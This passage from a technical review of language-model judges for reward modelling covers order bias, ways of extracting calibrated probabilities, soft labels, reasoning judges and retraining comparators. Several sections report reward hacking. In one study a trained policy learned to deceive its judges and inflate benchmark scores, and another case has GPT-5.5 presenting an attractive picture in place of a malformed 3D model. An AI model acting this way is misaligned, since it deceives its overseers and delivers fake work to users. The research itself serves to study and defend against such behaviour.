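| Both orders, averaged or built in | 2 | Doubles the cost |
| Reading each output separately | One per output | No side-by-side reading |

An antisymmetric comparator can still be uninformative. If a judge always picks the first output, averaging over the two orders gives 0.5 for every pair.

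Swapping the order also does not remove biases tied to the output itself, such as a preference for long answers. Xu and colleagues tested five judges that favoured elaborate wording, and a majority vote over both orders found 61% of the best answers, the same as counting wins. Their proof shows that length is harder to correct than order because the same output can appear in both positions but has only one length. A higher score for long outputs and a bias towards length therefore predict exactly the same choices. More comparisons don't help unless they include a short and a long version of the same content, where any preference must come from the wording.

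### DIAL: estimating the order effect along with the scores

Cai and colleagues give each judge its own scores and its own order effect b:

log-odds for y when shown first = r − r' + b

log-odds for y when shown second = r − r' − b

We can sometimes find b without showing any pair twice. Suppose A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and b is 2. We show A before B, B before C, and C before A. The log-odds for the first output are 3, 3 and 0. The score differences cancel around the loop, so the total of 6 must be three times b.

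In general, the comparisons must link all the outputs and include a loop around which the order effects don't cancel. Any loop of three pairs works, because an odd number of +b and −b terms can't add up to zero. But if a developer always shows the new policy's outputs first and an older model's outputs second, the order effects cancel around every loop. A bias towards the first position then looks exactly like an improvement in the policy.

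The method also assumes that scores fit the judge's preferences. If a judge has no order effect but prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 2/3, the same calculation gives an order effect of 0.69. Showing some pairs in both orders would reveal the mistake.

DIAL's second step extracts a shared set of scores from the corrected scores of many judges, then fits them to a small number of human comparisons. The simplest version assumes that human scores are a constant multiple of the shared scores, so only the multiplier has to be estimated from human labels. If that assumption holds, the expected excess loss with 20 items and 100 human comparisons is about 0.005, compared with about 0.095 when all the scores are estimated from the human labels alone.

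If people and judges rank the items differently, more labels won't fix the shared scores. DIAL therefore minimises

human loss + λ · judge loss

and lets the human comparisons change the shared scores too. It chooses λ by estimating how well each value would predict human comparisons left out of the fit.

Cai and colleagues collected 410,164 judgments from 21 judges on three sets of human comparisons, showing every pair in both orders. For a stress test, they took the five judges most sensitive to order, kept only 5% of the swapped runs and added eight artificial judges that picked the first output 90% of the time. DIAL's predictions of human choices stayed stable, while those of a pooled model that ignored order got much worse.

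On the largest set, which covers 20 chatbots, a model fitted only to human labels needed 800 of them to give finite scores in every random split of the data. DIAL ranked the chatbots well with fewer labels. A simpler way of combining the corrected judge scores with human labels did almost as well once it could be fitted. Its Kendall's τ, which measures agreement between rankings and equals 1 when they are identical, stayed within 0.013 of DIAL's. Most of the benefit may therefore come from the corrected judge scores and not from DIAL's way of fitting them to human labels.

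For prompts in languages other than English, a statistical test rejected the overall consensus on the shared scores in every split where the researchers could run it, but a consensus fitted only to those prompts passed. The items in all three data sets were whole chatbots, each with one score across all prompts. The results therefore support DIAL as a way to rank models, but they don't test its probabilities for individual outputs, which a policy trains on.

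### When one constant is too simple

Cai and colleagues cite *Judging the Judges* (2025), by Lin Shi and colleagues, for evidence that order sensitivity varies with the judge, the task and the difficulty of the comparison. However, a constant order effect can also produce more flips on difficult pairs. For example, an effect of 2 flips a pair with a gap of 1 but not a pair with a gap of 3. A better check is to take y's log-odds when it comes first, subtract its log-odds when it comes second, and halve the result. If the effect is constant, the result is the same for easy and difficult pairs, apart from noise.

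In a simulation, Cai and colleagues let the order effect vary between pairs with a standard deviation of up to 1, while DIAL still modelled it as constant for each judge. Kendall's τ with the true ranking fell from 0.97 to 0.93, compared with 0.89 for human labels alone. The loss was small, but the variation was random and unrelated to the outputs' quality. Variation that consistently favoured certain outputs could distort the ranking more, because it wouldn't average out over many pairs.

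Subtracting a single constant also leaves errors in individual comparisons. If the average effect is 2 but a particular pair has an effect of 3, the corrected log-odds are still off by 1. Averaging the log-odds from both orders cancels each pair's own effect, but it requires a second call to the comparator. That call is therefore easier to justify when each comparison becomes a reward than when thousands of comparisons go into one ranking.

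## Getting a probability out of a language model judge

A judge answers in text such as "A is better", which doesn't contain a probability. Anyone who wants a probability has to define it, and different definitions can give very different numbers for the same judge and outputs.

### Five definitions

If the judge answers with a single letter, a program can compute the probability for A as p_A / (p_A + p_B), the formula that the trained comparator of Dong and colleagues uses. Token probabilities of 0.48 for "A" and 0.12 for "B" give 0.80. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that token probabilities are the only confidence signal a language model has by construction. Developers have to elicit or interpret any other signal.

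Not every commercial model reveals its token probabilities. A developer can instead ask the same question N times with random sampling and count the n_A answers in favour of A:

P(y ≻ y' | x) = n_A / N

If seven out of ten sampled votes favor an output, the estimated probability that it is better is 0.70, with a standard error of about 14 percentage points. This estimate depends on the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. If the judge answers with a letter straight away, the log-odds are divided by the temperature, so a token probability of 0.75 gives an expected vote share of 0.75 at temperature 1, 0.83 at temperature 0.7 and 1 at temperature 0.

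The judge can also write the probability down. If it states a chance of q percent that A is better, then

P(y ≻ y' | x) = q / 100

The prompt can ask the judge to state its confidence in its verdict, so an answer of "B, 80%" gives A a probability of 0.20. This method needs one call and no access to token probabilities. However, the stated confidence may not match how often the judge chooses each output. A judge could state 80% confidence in A and still choose A every time it is asked.

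A fourth method has the judge grade each output separately, and turns the gap between the grades s and s' into a probability:

P(y ≻ y' | x) = σ( (s − s') / c )

Here c is the difference in grades that corresponds to log-odds of 1. Grades of 8 and 6 with c = 2 give σ(1) = 0.73. The judge doesn't supply c, so the developer has to choose it or fit it to human comparisons.

Finally, a developer can ask a panel of J different judges and count the J_A judges that choose A:

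P(y ≻ y' | x) = J_A / J

If three out of four judges prefer A, the estimated probability is 0.75. This may not match the share of people who would choose A, because the judges aren't a random sample of people, and models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes. The estimate also leaves out how confident each judge was, but including confidence doesn't always help. *Who can we trust?* (2026) reports that scores fitted to a single judge's verdicts alone sometimes rank outputs better than scores fitted to its probabilities, which often contradict one another.

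### Separate grades often tie

Judges that grade outputs from 0 to 100 use few of the available values, so they often fail to separate two outputs. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 graded answers to 5,000 chatbot prompts on this scale. It used only about 20 different grades, and 66.5% of comparisons between similar answers to the same prompt ended in a tie. Its grades correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores supplied with the data, but much of that came from agreement about which prompts had good answers overall. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27.

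Landesberg measured the damage by letting the judge pick the best answer to each prompt and comparing the average reference scores of three kinds of pick:

share of possible gain = (judge's pick − random pick) / (best pick − random pick)

If random picks average 0.70, the best answers average 0.80 and the judge's picks average 0.73, the judge captures 30% of the possible gain. With four candidates per prompt, GPT-5's grades captured 21.0%.

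The same judge then compared 7,000 pairs of answers directly and could answer A, B or tie. Landesberg set these verdicts against the ones implied by the separate grades:

| Method | Ties | Agreement with reference when neither tied | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate grades | 59.8% | 75.2% | 21.1% |
| Direct comparison | 3.9% | 81.1% | 61.2% |

The judge gave both answers the same grade on 3,662 pairs whose reference scores differed. When it compared the answers directly, it picked a winner in 97.9% of these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time. So the judge could usually tell the answers apart even when it graded them the same.

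The size of the gain is less certain. In 500 of the 7,000 pairs, one answer was deliberately bad, and nearly perfect accuracy on those pairs inflates the share of the gain. The comparison also used only one judge. When Landesberg had five other judges grade answers to 500 of the prompts, GPT-5.2 tied on only 24.8% of pairs and its grades captured 69.4% of the possible gain with four candidates. Llama-3.3-70B tied on 60.7% and captured 18.6%. Direct comparison may therefore add much less for a judge that already grades well.

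With four candidates the evidence for comparing is mixed. On 3,741 prompts, ranking answers by their wins in the available comparisons raised the share of the gain from 20.7% to 51.3%, but hardly any of these prompts had all six comparisons. In two small tests that did run all six, comparing did worse than grading:

| Judge | Prompts | Separate grades | All six comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
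| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens. GPT-5's grades captured far more of the gain here than in the main experiment, so the tests evidently differ in more than the method of judging. The GPT-5 result is weak evidence against comparing because it comes from only 40 prompts. In MatrixReward's training runs, comparisons did better than grades.

### Reading more than the top grade

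A developer can remove many ties by reading the probability of every possible grade, as in the reward models that predict a distribution over ratings. Suppose these are the probabilities for two outputs:

| Grade | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0 |

The most probable grade is 7 for both, so the written grades tie. But A's average grade is 7.6 and B's is 6.6. If we draw the two grades independently and count a tie as half a win, A's probability of winning is 0.85.

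Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested this on RewardBench in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. With grades from 1 to 9, the most probable grades tied on 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama-3.1-8B. On those tied pairs, comparing the average grades was 72% accurate for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama. Overall accuracy rose from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama. Allowing grades up to 99 didn't reduce ties for GPT-4o, whose most probable grades then tied on 20% of pairs.

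The researchers also tried another way of turning two sets of grade probabilities into a preference between −1 and 1:

preference = average of (s − s') / [ average of |s − s'| + standard deviation of (s − s') ]

In the example this gives 0.55. Adding 1 and halving the result gives a probability of 0.77. Neither formula is clearly better. For GPT-4o, the formula that gives 0.85 had the lower squared error on RewardBench (0.096 against 0.102), while the one that gives 0.77 had the lower error on MT-Bench (0.097 against 0.103). The choice matters more for training than for picking a winner, because both formulas pick A, but the push on A from P − 1/2 is 0.35 under the first and 0.27 under the second.

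If a model's token probabilities are unavailable, grading each answer several times can serve the same purpose. Landesberg found that two or more of the four candidates tied for the top grade on 99% of prompts, but averaging five sampled grades per answer reduced this to 29%.

### Stated probabilities, token probabilities and votes

Landesberg also compared two kinds of probability on 490 pairs. In one test the judge had to answer with a letter, and the program read the token probabilities. In the other, the judge had to write the probability that A was better, and nothing else. The table groups pairs by the probability that each method gave to A, and shows the average probability in each group next to how often A really won:

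| Range | Stated probability | A won | Token probability | A won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.17 | 12% | 0.03 | 31% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.29 | 41% | 0.31 | 57% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.43 | 53% | 0.50 | 38% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.69 | 46% | 0.69 | 36% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.88 | 76% | 0.98 | 61% |

The average gap between the judge's probability that A would win and how often A won was 0.12 for stated probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities. This average gives every probability range equal weight, whereas the expected calibration error (ECE) weights each range by its number of pairs. Most of the token probabilities were below 0.2 or above 0.8, where the gaps were 0.29 and 0.37, so their ECE would probably be higher than 0.27. The stated probabilities weren't good either, since A won less often when the judge gave it 0.69 than when the judge gave it 0.43.

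Landesberg suggests that asking for a number makes the judge's answer reflect its uncertainty, whereas a judge that must answer with a letter is very confident even when it is wrong. However, the evidence is one small test, and Landesberg doesn't name the judge. The order in which the two outputs are shown may also explain some of the false confidence in token probabilities. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) averages the judge's preference probability over both orders and computes an uncertainty score from the average. This score was better calibrated than standard measures of confidence across several sets of comparisons.

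Stated confidence doesn't reliably beat repeated voting. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, tested judges that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. They compared the confidence that each judge stated with the share of ten sampled verdicts that agreed with the majority. They also trained a probe, a simple linear model that reads the judge's internal activations at the last token and predicts whether its verdict is right. On human preference data, the ECEs were:

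| Judge | Stated confidence | Share of ten votes | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.166 | 0.143 | 0.093 |
| Llama 70B | 0.121 | 0.223 | 0.047 |
| Llama Scout | 0.089 | 0.325 | 0.058 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.194 | 0.065 | 0.077 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.223 | 0.193 | 0.171 |

Votes were much better for Qwen and much worse for the two larger Llama models, but the judges also used different answer formats, so the difference may not come from the models. The probe did best for four of the five judges, with about a tenth of the computation that voting needs. But it requires labeled comparisons and access to the model's activations, and it was usually underconfident on the easier RewardBench. With Qwen 32B, for example, its error there was 0.106, compared with 0.027 for stated confidence. Developers should therefore test the exact definition of probability they plan to use, with the same judge and kind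 of data.

### Soft labels in early systems

Developers were training on judges' token probabilities well before these comparisons. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used a language model instead of people to compare replies for harmlessness. The model read a conversation, two candidate replies marked (A) and (B), and one of 16 written principles, picked at random. The prompt ended where the answer would go, and the researchers normalised the probabilities the model gave to (A) and (B) at that point. They used the results as soft labels to train a preference model, which then supplied the reward.

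If the judge's probability for A is 0.6, the soft label is 0.6 and the hard label is 1. Bai and colleagues found that soft labels led to much better results, based on their judgment of the quality and variety of the policy's replies rather than a measured difference in win rates. They suspected that soft labels worked better because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated.

Soft labels stopped working when the model reasoned step by step before answering. The model usually stated in its reasoning which reply was better, so it then gave the matching label a probability close to 1. Policies trained on these labels gave more extreme replies. Limiting the probabilities to between 0.2 and 0.8 helped slightly, and limiting them to between 0.4 and 0.6 helped more.

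The tighter limit reduces a probability of 0.99 to 0.6, which lowers its log-odds from 4.60 to 0.41, but it also reduces 0.7 to 0.6. Since almost every probability was already near 0 or 1, almost every label ended up at 0.4 or 0.6. The limit therefore made the preference model less confident, but it couldn't restore the difference between close and clear pairs.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, used the same definition with the tokens "1" and "2", and averaged the probabilities over both orders of the summaries. To add reasoning, they had the judge explain which summary was better, appended its explanation and the words "Preferred Summary=" to the prompt, and then read the probabilities of the next token. With their detailed instructions, adding this explanation step raised the judge's agreement with people on summaries from 77.4% to 78.0%. They trained a reward model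 on the soft labels, and people liked the resulting policy's summaries as often as those of a policy trained on human labels.

### Averaging over written reasoning

Wang and colleagues measured how much reasoning reduces the standard deviation of a judge's possible verdicts. Verdicts were on a scale from 0 to 1, so a judge that split its probability equally between A and B would have a standard deviation of 0.5. On pairs of outputs from RewardBench, GPT-4o averaged 0.065 without reasoning and 0.002 with it. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.318 without reasoning and 0.215 with it.

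The uncertainty hasn't necessarily disappeared. It may now lie in which reasoning the judge happens to write. Suppose that in half of its attempts the judge notices a factual error in B and then gives A a probability of 0.95. In the other half it notices that A is long-winded and gives A a probability of 0.15. A program that reads the verdict after one attempt will report one of these numbers, although the chance that this judge picks A is

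(0.95 + 0.15) / 2 = 0.55

In general, if o₁ to o_n are n independently sampled reasonings, the estimate is

P(y ≻ y' | x) ≈ (1/n) Σ P(y ≻ y' | x, o_i)

We should average the probabilities across reasonings, not the log-odds. Averaging log-odds suits the two orders of presentation because the order effect cancels, but there is no similar effect to cancel across reasonings. In the example, averaging the log-odds would give 0.65, which is not how often the judge picks A.

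When each reasoning leads to a near-certain verdict, this average is practically the share of votes over repeated samples, and it is just as noisy. If the true value is 0.55, the standard error is 16 percentage points with ten reasonings and 5 with about 100. One reasoning per pair is enough for a method that weights its updates by P − 1/2, because the errors average out over many updates. They don't reliably average out in methods that use the logarithm or log-odds of P.

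Averaging also doesn't guarantee more accurate verdicts. In an experiment by Lee and colleagues, a judge that wrote a single reasoning at temperature 0 agreed with people on 78.0% of pairs of summaries. Averaging over 16 sampled reasonings lowered agreement to 76.2% at temperature 0.3 and 72.8% at temperature 1. Four samples did about as well as sixteen, so the drop wasn't caused by too few samples. The researchers suspect that random sampling produced worse reasoning. They measured only agreement, so the averaged probabilities may still have been better calibrated.

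Leaving out the reasoning would keep the spread, but it can reduce accuracy. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested small Qwen 3 models with reasoning mode on and off. With reasoning, the 4-billion-parameter judge was 10.5 percentage points more accurate on RewardBench and used 1.8 times the computation. Its accuracy on mathematics and code rose from 77.1% to 96.1%. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o was slightly more accurate on RewardBench without a written explanation (90.5% against 88.6%). Models trained to reason at length may gain more from reasoning than older models asked for a brief explanation, and the gain is probably largest on hard questions with a correct answer.

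### Training a judge that reasons

Human comparisons record which output won, but not the reasoning that a judge should write. To train a reasoning judge on them, we can minimise the usual loss, −ln P for the output that people chose, with P averaged over reasonings. Suppose people chose A in the example above. The loss is then

−ln( (0.95 + 0.15) / 2 ) = 0.60

It would be easier to compute the loss separately for each reasoning and average the results, but that gives a different number:

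( −ln 0.95 − ln 0.15 ) / 2 = 0.97

A loss of 0.97 corresponds to a probability of 0.38, so averaging the logs treats this judge as if it leaned towards B, although it picks A 55% of the time. By Jensen's inequality, the average of the logs is never greater than the log of the average, and the two are equal only if every reasoning leads to the same probability.

The two losses also teach different things. The average of the logs is dominated by the reasoning that led to 0.15. It pushes up the log-odds of A after that reasoning by 0.43, compared with 0.12 for the log of the average. In other words, it tries much harder to make the judge answer A even after an argument for B. The log of the average does more to make the good reasoning itself more common. Each reasoning gets a weight equal to its share of the total probability:

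w_i = P_i / Σ_j P_j

which is 0.95 / 1.10 = 0.86 for the first reasoning and 0.14 for the second.

Feng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling*, built a training method on this principle. Their judge doesn't compare the outputs side by side. For each output separately, it writes an assessment and then answers a question such as "Is this response good?", and the program reads the probability of "Yes". If p(y) is the average of this probability over the assessments of y, then

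P(y ≻ y' | x) = p(y) / ( p(y) + p(y') )

This is a Bradley–Terry model in which p(y) is the strength of y. If two assessments of y give "Yes" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, and two of y' give 0.3 and 0.1, the averages are 0.6 and 0.2, so y wins with probability 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75.

If people chose y, one training step for this pair works as follows:

1. The judge samples several assessments of each output (four in the experiments), and the program computes P from the averages.
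2. As in ordinary Bradley–Terry training, the program multiplies the whole update by 1 − P, which is 0.25 here.
3. It gives each assessment a weight equal to its share of the "Yes" probability for that output. For y, the weights are 0.9 / 1.2 = 0.75 and 0.3 / 1.2 = 0.25.
4. For y, it makes "Yes" more likely after each assessment, and makes the assessments themselves more likely, in proportion to their weights. For y' it does the opposite.

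The estimated update direction is slightly biased because the program divides by an estimated average. The bias shrinks as the number of samples grows.

Feng and colleagues trained judges from four language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on three kinds of human or constructed preference. These are the accuracies for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Training method | Helpful and harmless | Following instructions | Mathematics |
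|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry score, no reasoning | 67.4% | 63.4% | 80.4% |
| Direct comparison, no reasoning | 67.1% | 50.0% | 71.9% |
| Direct comparison with reasoning, rewarded for the right verdict | 65.3% | 53.4% | 50.2% |
| Bradley–Terry Policy Optimization | 72.2% | 65.2% | 84.2% |

Their method came first in all twelve combinations of model and test, beating the plain Bradley–Terry score by 1.3 to 9.1 percentage points. With the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, removing the factor 1 − P lowered accuracy in mathematics from 81.6% to 62.1%. Training a plain Bradley–Terry model on assessments the untrained judge had written in advance added at most about one point. The judge apparently has to learn which assessments are useful, not just have some text to read.

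The comparison with plain Bradley–Terry is the most informative. Direct comparison with reasoning scored close to chance in mathematics for all four models, which looks more like failed training than a fair test of the approach. These judges had no initial training on worked examples, which such methods usually rely on, and formatting errors counted against them. A published judge that had this initial training still reached only 55.0% on the mathematics test, or 55.9% after further training on the researchers' data. The weakness can't be general, though, because the small judges of Jayarao and colleagues compared outputs directly and benefited greatly from reasoning.

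The accuracy figures also don't test the averaged probability, because to save computation, each judge wrote only one assessment per output in the final tests, at temperature 0. The results therefore support averaging over reasonings during training, but don't show whether the average would be well calibrated as a reward.

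## Choosing between a learned comparator and a fixed judge

The simplest option is to prompt a general language model to compare outputs and keep it fixed while the policy trains. A developer can also train a comparator on human comparisons, then either freeze it or keep refitting it to new comparisons of the policy's latest outputs.

| | Prompted general model | Trained once, then frozen | Retrained as the policy changes |
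|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | No training, but a call to a large model for each verdict | One set of comparisons and one training run | New comparisons and a new training run every round |
| Whose preferences | Its developer's, steered by the prompt | The raters' | Those of whoever labels each round |
| How it goes stale | The policy moves away from outputs on which anyone checked the judge | The policy moves away from the training data | Only between rounds |
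| How a policy exploits it | Any weakness stays open for the whole run | The same, plus errors on unfamiliar outputs | Through new weaknesses, or ones that the labelers share |

These options can overlap. A comparator trained on a language model's labels learns that model's preferences rather than those of human raters.

A prompted model's preferences depend on both its prompt and how its developer trained it. *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) gave the same stories to language models trained to have different characters and found that the judge's character shifted the scores.

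A fixed judge may also be out of date before training starts. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an automated judge that opens finished work, such as floor plans and 3D models, and decides whether a client would accept it. The researchers calibrated the judge on earlier models but concluded that human judges remain necessary. In one case, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom made by an image generator, while its actual 3D model was malformed, so a comparator that saw only the picture would have rewarded the fake.

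### What retraining gains

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested retraining with a reward model of 7 billion parameters in place of human raters. This let them measure how far the policy's reward drifted from the preferences it was supposed to follow. The policy had 410 million parameters and the reward models that trained it had 70 or 160 million. Each of four rounds ran like this:

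1. The current policy answered 1,000 prompts twice, and the large model labeled the better answer.
2. The researchers trained a new reward model on the labels.
3. The policy trained against that reward model for 6,000 steps.

Exploitation shrank from round to round, and the policy's score from the large model rose. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some exploitation remained after the fourth under every design. Training each reward model on all the comparisons so far worked much better than using only the latest ones. This takes more compute each round, but the older comparisons presumably help the reward model keep giving low scores to the kinds of bad outputs seen in earlier rounds.

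Retraining the comparator doesn't undo what the policy has already learned. When the policy continued from its previous weights, it often failed to recover from early exploitation. Restarting it from the original model each round was more reliable but left less room for improvement. Nearly every method was run with eight random seeds, so the main results are unlikely to be due to chance. However, the trained models were tiny, and the large model gave consistent labels at no cost. Human raters would have to be paid for new labels every round.

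### Reasoning judges and the policies that exploit them

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested frozen judges on a larger scale in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They treated the grades that gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, gave to answers as correct, and used about 164,000 of these 0-to-9 grades to train smaller Qwen3 judges. Some judges learned to predict the grade directly. Others first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning, and then trained on a reward for grades close to its own.

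The judges then trained policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps. Running a reasoning judge took four machines with eight GPUs each for about 120 hours, and training the policy took the same number of machines. Both the training judge and gpt-oss-120b scored the policies on 1,000 new prompts.

Almost every policy eventually got close to the maximum score from the judge that trained it. The scores from gpt-oss-120b were very different:

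| Judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Policy's score from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with written criteria | 0.897 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning, trained only on reward | 0.860 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning, imitated gpt-oss-120b first | 0.859 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, imitated gpt-oss-120b first | 0.893 | Kept rising |

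Agreement here is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Agreement hardly predicted how well a judge would work in training. The 4B reasoning judge had the lowest agreement in the table, but the policy trained with it did well. The judge with the highest agreement produced a policy whose score collapsed. Larger judges without reasoning delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it either.

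The rising scores were also misleading. The researchers read 100 outputs from one of the successful policies and found that it had learned a consistent way of deceiving the judge instead of answering the prompts. They rewrote the instructions for gpt-oss-120b to target the trick, but the model still failed to detect it. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which judges the public benchmark Arena-Hard-V2. The 8-billion-parameter policy scored 89.6% on creative writing in that benchmark, ahead of the far more capable Gemini 2.5 with 85.2%.

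Reasoning therefore made the judges harder to exploit in ways that gpt-oss-120b could detect, but the policy found a weakness that the judges and gpt-oss-120b shared. The judges may have picked up some of the larger model's weaknesses by imitating its reasoning. So a second language model is a weak check on the first, even if it is larger or comes from another family. In this case, reading a sample of outputs was enough to reveal the problem.

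Liu and colleagues also trained judges that compared two outputs. The judge with reasoning agreed with gpt-oss-120b on 94.8% of pairs, compared with 90.0% for the judge without reasoning. Each output's reward was the share of the other outputs in its group that it beat. On the same machines, training a policy this way took about six times as long as with a judge that graded outputs one at a time, so the researchers ran only a small test. The results followed the same pattern as before. The policy trained with the reasoning judge again did well by deceiving judges, so comparing outputs did not prevent exploitation in this test.

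### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

The usual way to train a reasoning judge on human comparisons is to reward it for the correct verdict. The judge writes several assessments of the same pair, and each earns 1 if its verdict matches the human choice and 0 if it doesn't. Training then makes an assessment more or less likely according to its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

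If four of eight assessments reach the right verdict, the average and standard deviation of their rewards are both 0.5, so every word of a correct assessment gets an advantage of 1. Training therefore reinforces an assessment that happens to reach the right verdict after a false argument as strongly as one that identifies the real error.

Guessing matters more in judging pairs than in mathematics, because a guess between two verdicts is right half the time, while a wrong argument in mathematics rarely leads to the right number. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' critiques with critiques that people had written for the same pairs. Among correct verdicts, the share with a flawed critique was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter judge trained on verdicts.

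These figures are probably somewhat too high, because a judge's reason can be valid even if the human critic didn't mention it. Gemini 2.5 Pro also did the matching, and this method classified about 92% of critiques correctly in a check on 49 examples.

The researchers' remedy was to add a bonus for good reasons:

| Assessment | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrong verdict | 0 |
| Right verdict, critique doesn't match | 1 |
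| Right verdict, critique matches the human one | 1 + λ |

Here λ is between 0 and 1. A critique matches the human's if its F1 score for the main points is above 0.5. F1 combines the share of the human's points that the judge found with the share of the judge's points that the human also made. Rewarding only the number of human points found tended to encourage judges to exploit the reward, presumably because a judge could score well by listing every possible complaint.

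Most preference data have no human critiques, so the researchers used the examples that did to train a second model to predict the reward. They compared freezing this model with continuing to update it. As the judge's critiques changed during training, the frozen model became less accurate, while the updated one stayed accurate. Judges trained with the updated model were also consistently better. The whole method made each training step 26% longer for a 7B judge and 17% longer for a 32B one.

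The 7B judge's results on seven benchmarks average 63.4%, compared with 61.6% without the bonus. (Wang and colleagues report an average of 64.8%, which doesn't match their individual results.) The difference was larger when each judge was used to train a policy for 100 steps. Averaged over four evaluating models, the policy trained with the bonus judge won 52.3% of direct comparisons and lost 39.4%, and its answers were shorter. A small gain in a judge's accuracy may therefore come with a larger gain in its usefulness for training, although all four evaluators were language models.

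### Learning from written feedback

A judge can also reason carefully and still fail because it applied the wrong criterion. The reward for a correct verdict doesn't show which criterion should have decided the case, but annotators often write this down. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, used these notes in four steps:

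1. The judge reads a prompt and two outputs and writes an assessment.
2. A copy of the same model reads the assessment too, along with the annotator's one- or two-sentence reason.
3. At each token, the program compares the probabilities that the judge and the copy give to every possible next token.
4. Training moves the judge's probabilities towards the copy's.

The judge is never given the reason, so it has to learn to find such reasons on its own. In one example, the judge was about to assess a story on originality, but the annotator had stressed verifiable facts. The copy gave more weight to alternatives such as correctness and fidelity.

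The researchers suspected that copying every token would teach the judge particular phrases. They therefore dropped the 70% of tokens where the annotator's reason had most increased the copy's certainty, and trained on the rest. These are the accuracies for judges with 30 billion parameters:

| Training | Chat | Factuality | Mathematics | Average of two benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the correct verdict | 74.1% | 71.8% | 87.4% | 80.3% |
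| Written feedback, all tokens | 76.7% | 78.5% | 81.4% | 80.2% |
| Written feedback, selected tokens | 80.5% | 79.2% | 84.2% | 82.5% |

The chat results come from RM-Bench, and the factuality and mathematics results come from RewardBench 2. Written feedback helped where it was difficult to choose a criterion, while the plain reward did better on this mathematics test, where correctness is the obvious criterion. Using all the tokens gave no overall advantage, so the choice of tokens mattered as well as the feedback.

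Hong and colleagues then had each judge pick the best of eight pieces of creative writing in a knockout tournament. Claude Sonnet 5 preferred the picks of the judge trained on verdicts to reference answers 55.6% of the time, and those of the judge trained on selected tokens 63.2% of the time. No policy was trained on either judge's verdicts, so the test doesn't show how well either judge would perform once a policy adapts to it.

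### Training on pairs, scoring one at a time

A judge can be trained on comparisons and later score outputs one at a time. In *IRPO* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026), the judge writes several assessments of the winning output and several of the losing one, each ending in a score from 0 to 10. An assessment of the winner gets a reward of 1 if its score is above the loser's median score, and −1 otherwise. An assessment of the loser gets 1 if its score is below the winner's median. If the loser's scores are 5, 6 and 7, then scores of 8, 7 and 5 for the winner get rewards of 1, 1 and −1.

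An earlier version gave a larger reward for a larger gap between the scores. The judge then scored almost everything 0 or 10, and training collapsed. A fixed reward doesn't increase when the judge exaggerates small differences.

On four sets of benchmark comparisons, the resulting 32B judge averages 78.1%, compared with 82.0% for RRM-32B, which compares two outputs. Averaging eight assessments per output raises the first judge's average to 82.1%. Part of that gain comes from breaking ties, which occurred in 7% to 17% of pairs.

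Song and colleagues also trained a policy with the 7B version of their judge and set it against published results for a policy trained with RRM-7B:

| Judge | Judge calls per prompt | MMLU-Pro | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-7B, comparing outputs | 32 | 56.4% | 41.0% |
| IRPO-7B, scoring outputs singly | 8 | 57.3% | 43.3% |

The single-output judge did slightly better with a quarter of the calls, even though RRM compared each of the eight outputs with only four others. But the RRM results come from a different paper, so other differences in training could explain gaps of one or two points. Both tests use questions with correct answers, and it may be easier to grade outputs consistently one at a time on such questions than on open-ended writing.

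*IRPM*, a later version of the same work, reports that the approach needs 100 scores for 100 candidate answers, instead of nearly 5,000 comparisons. In MatrixReward's training runs, however, comparisons did clearly better than individual grades, possibly because the judge had not been specially trained to give comparable grades. A developer who can train the judge probably has less reason to use comparisons during policy training.

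### Replacing a proprietary judge

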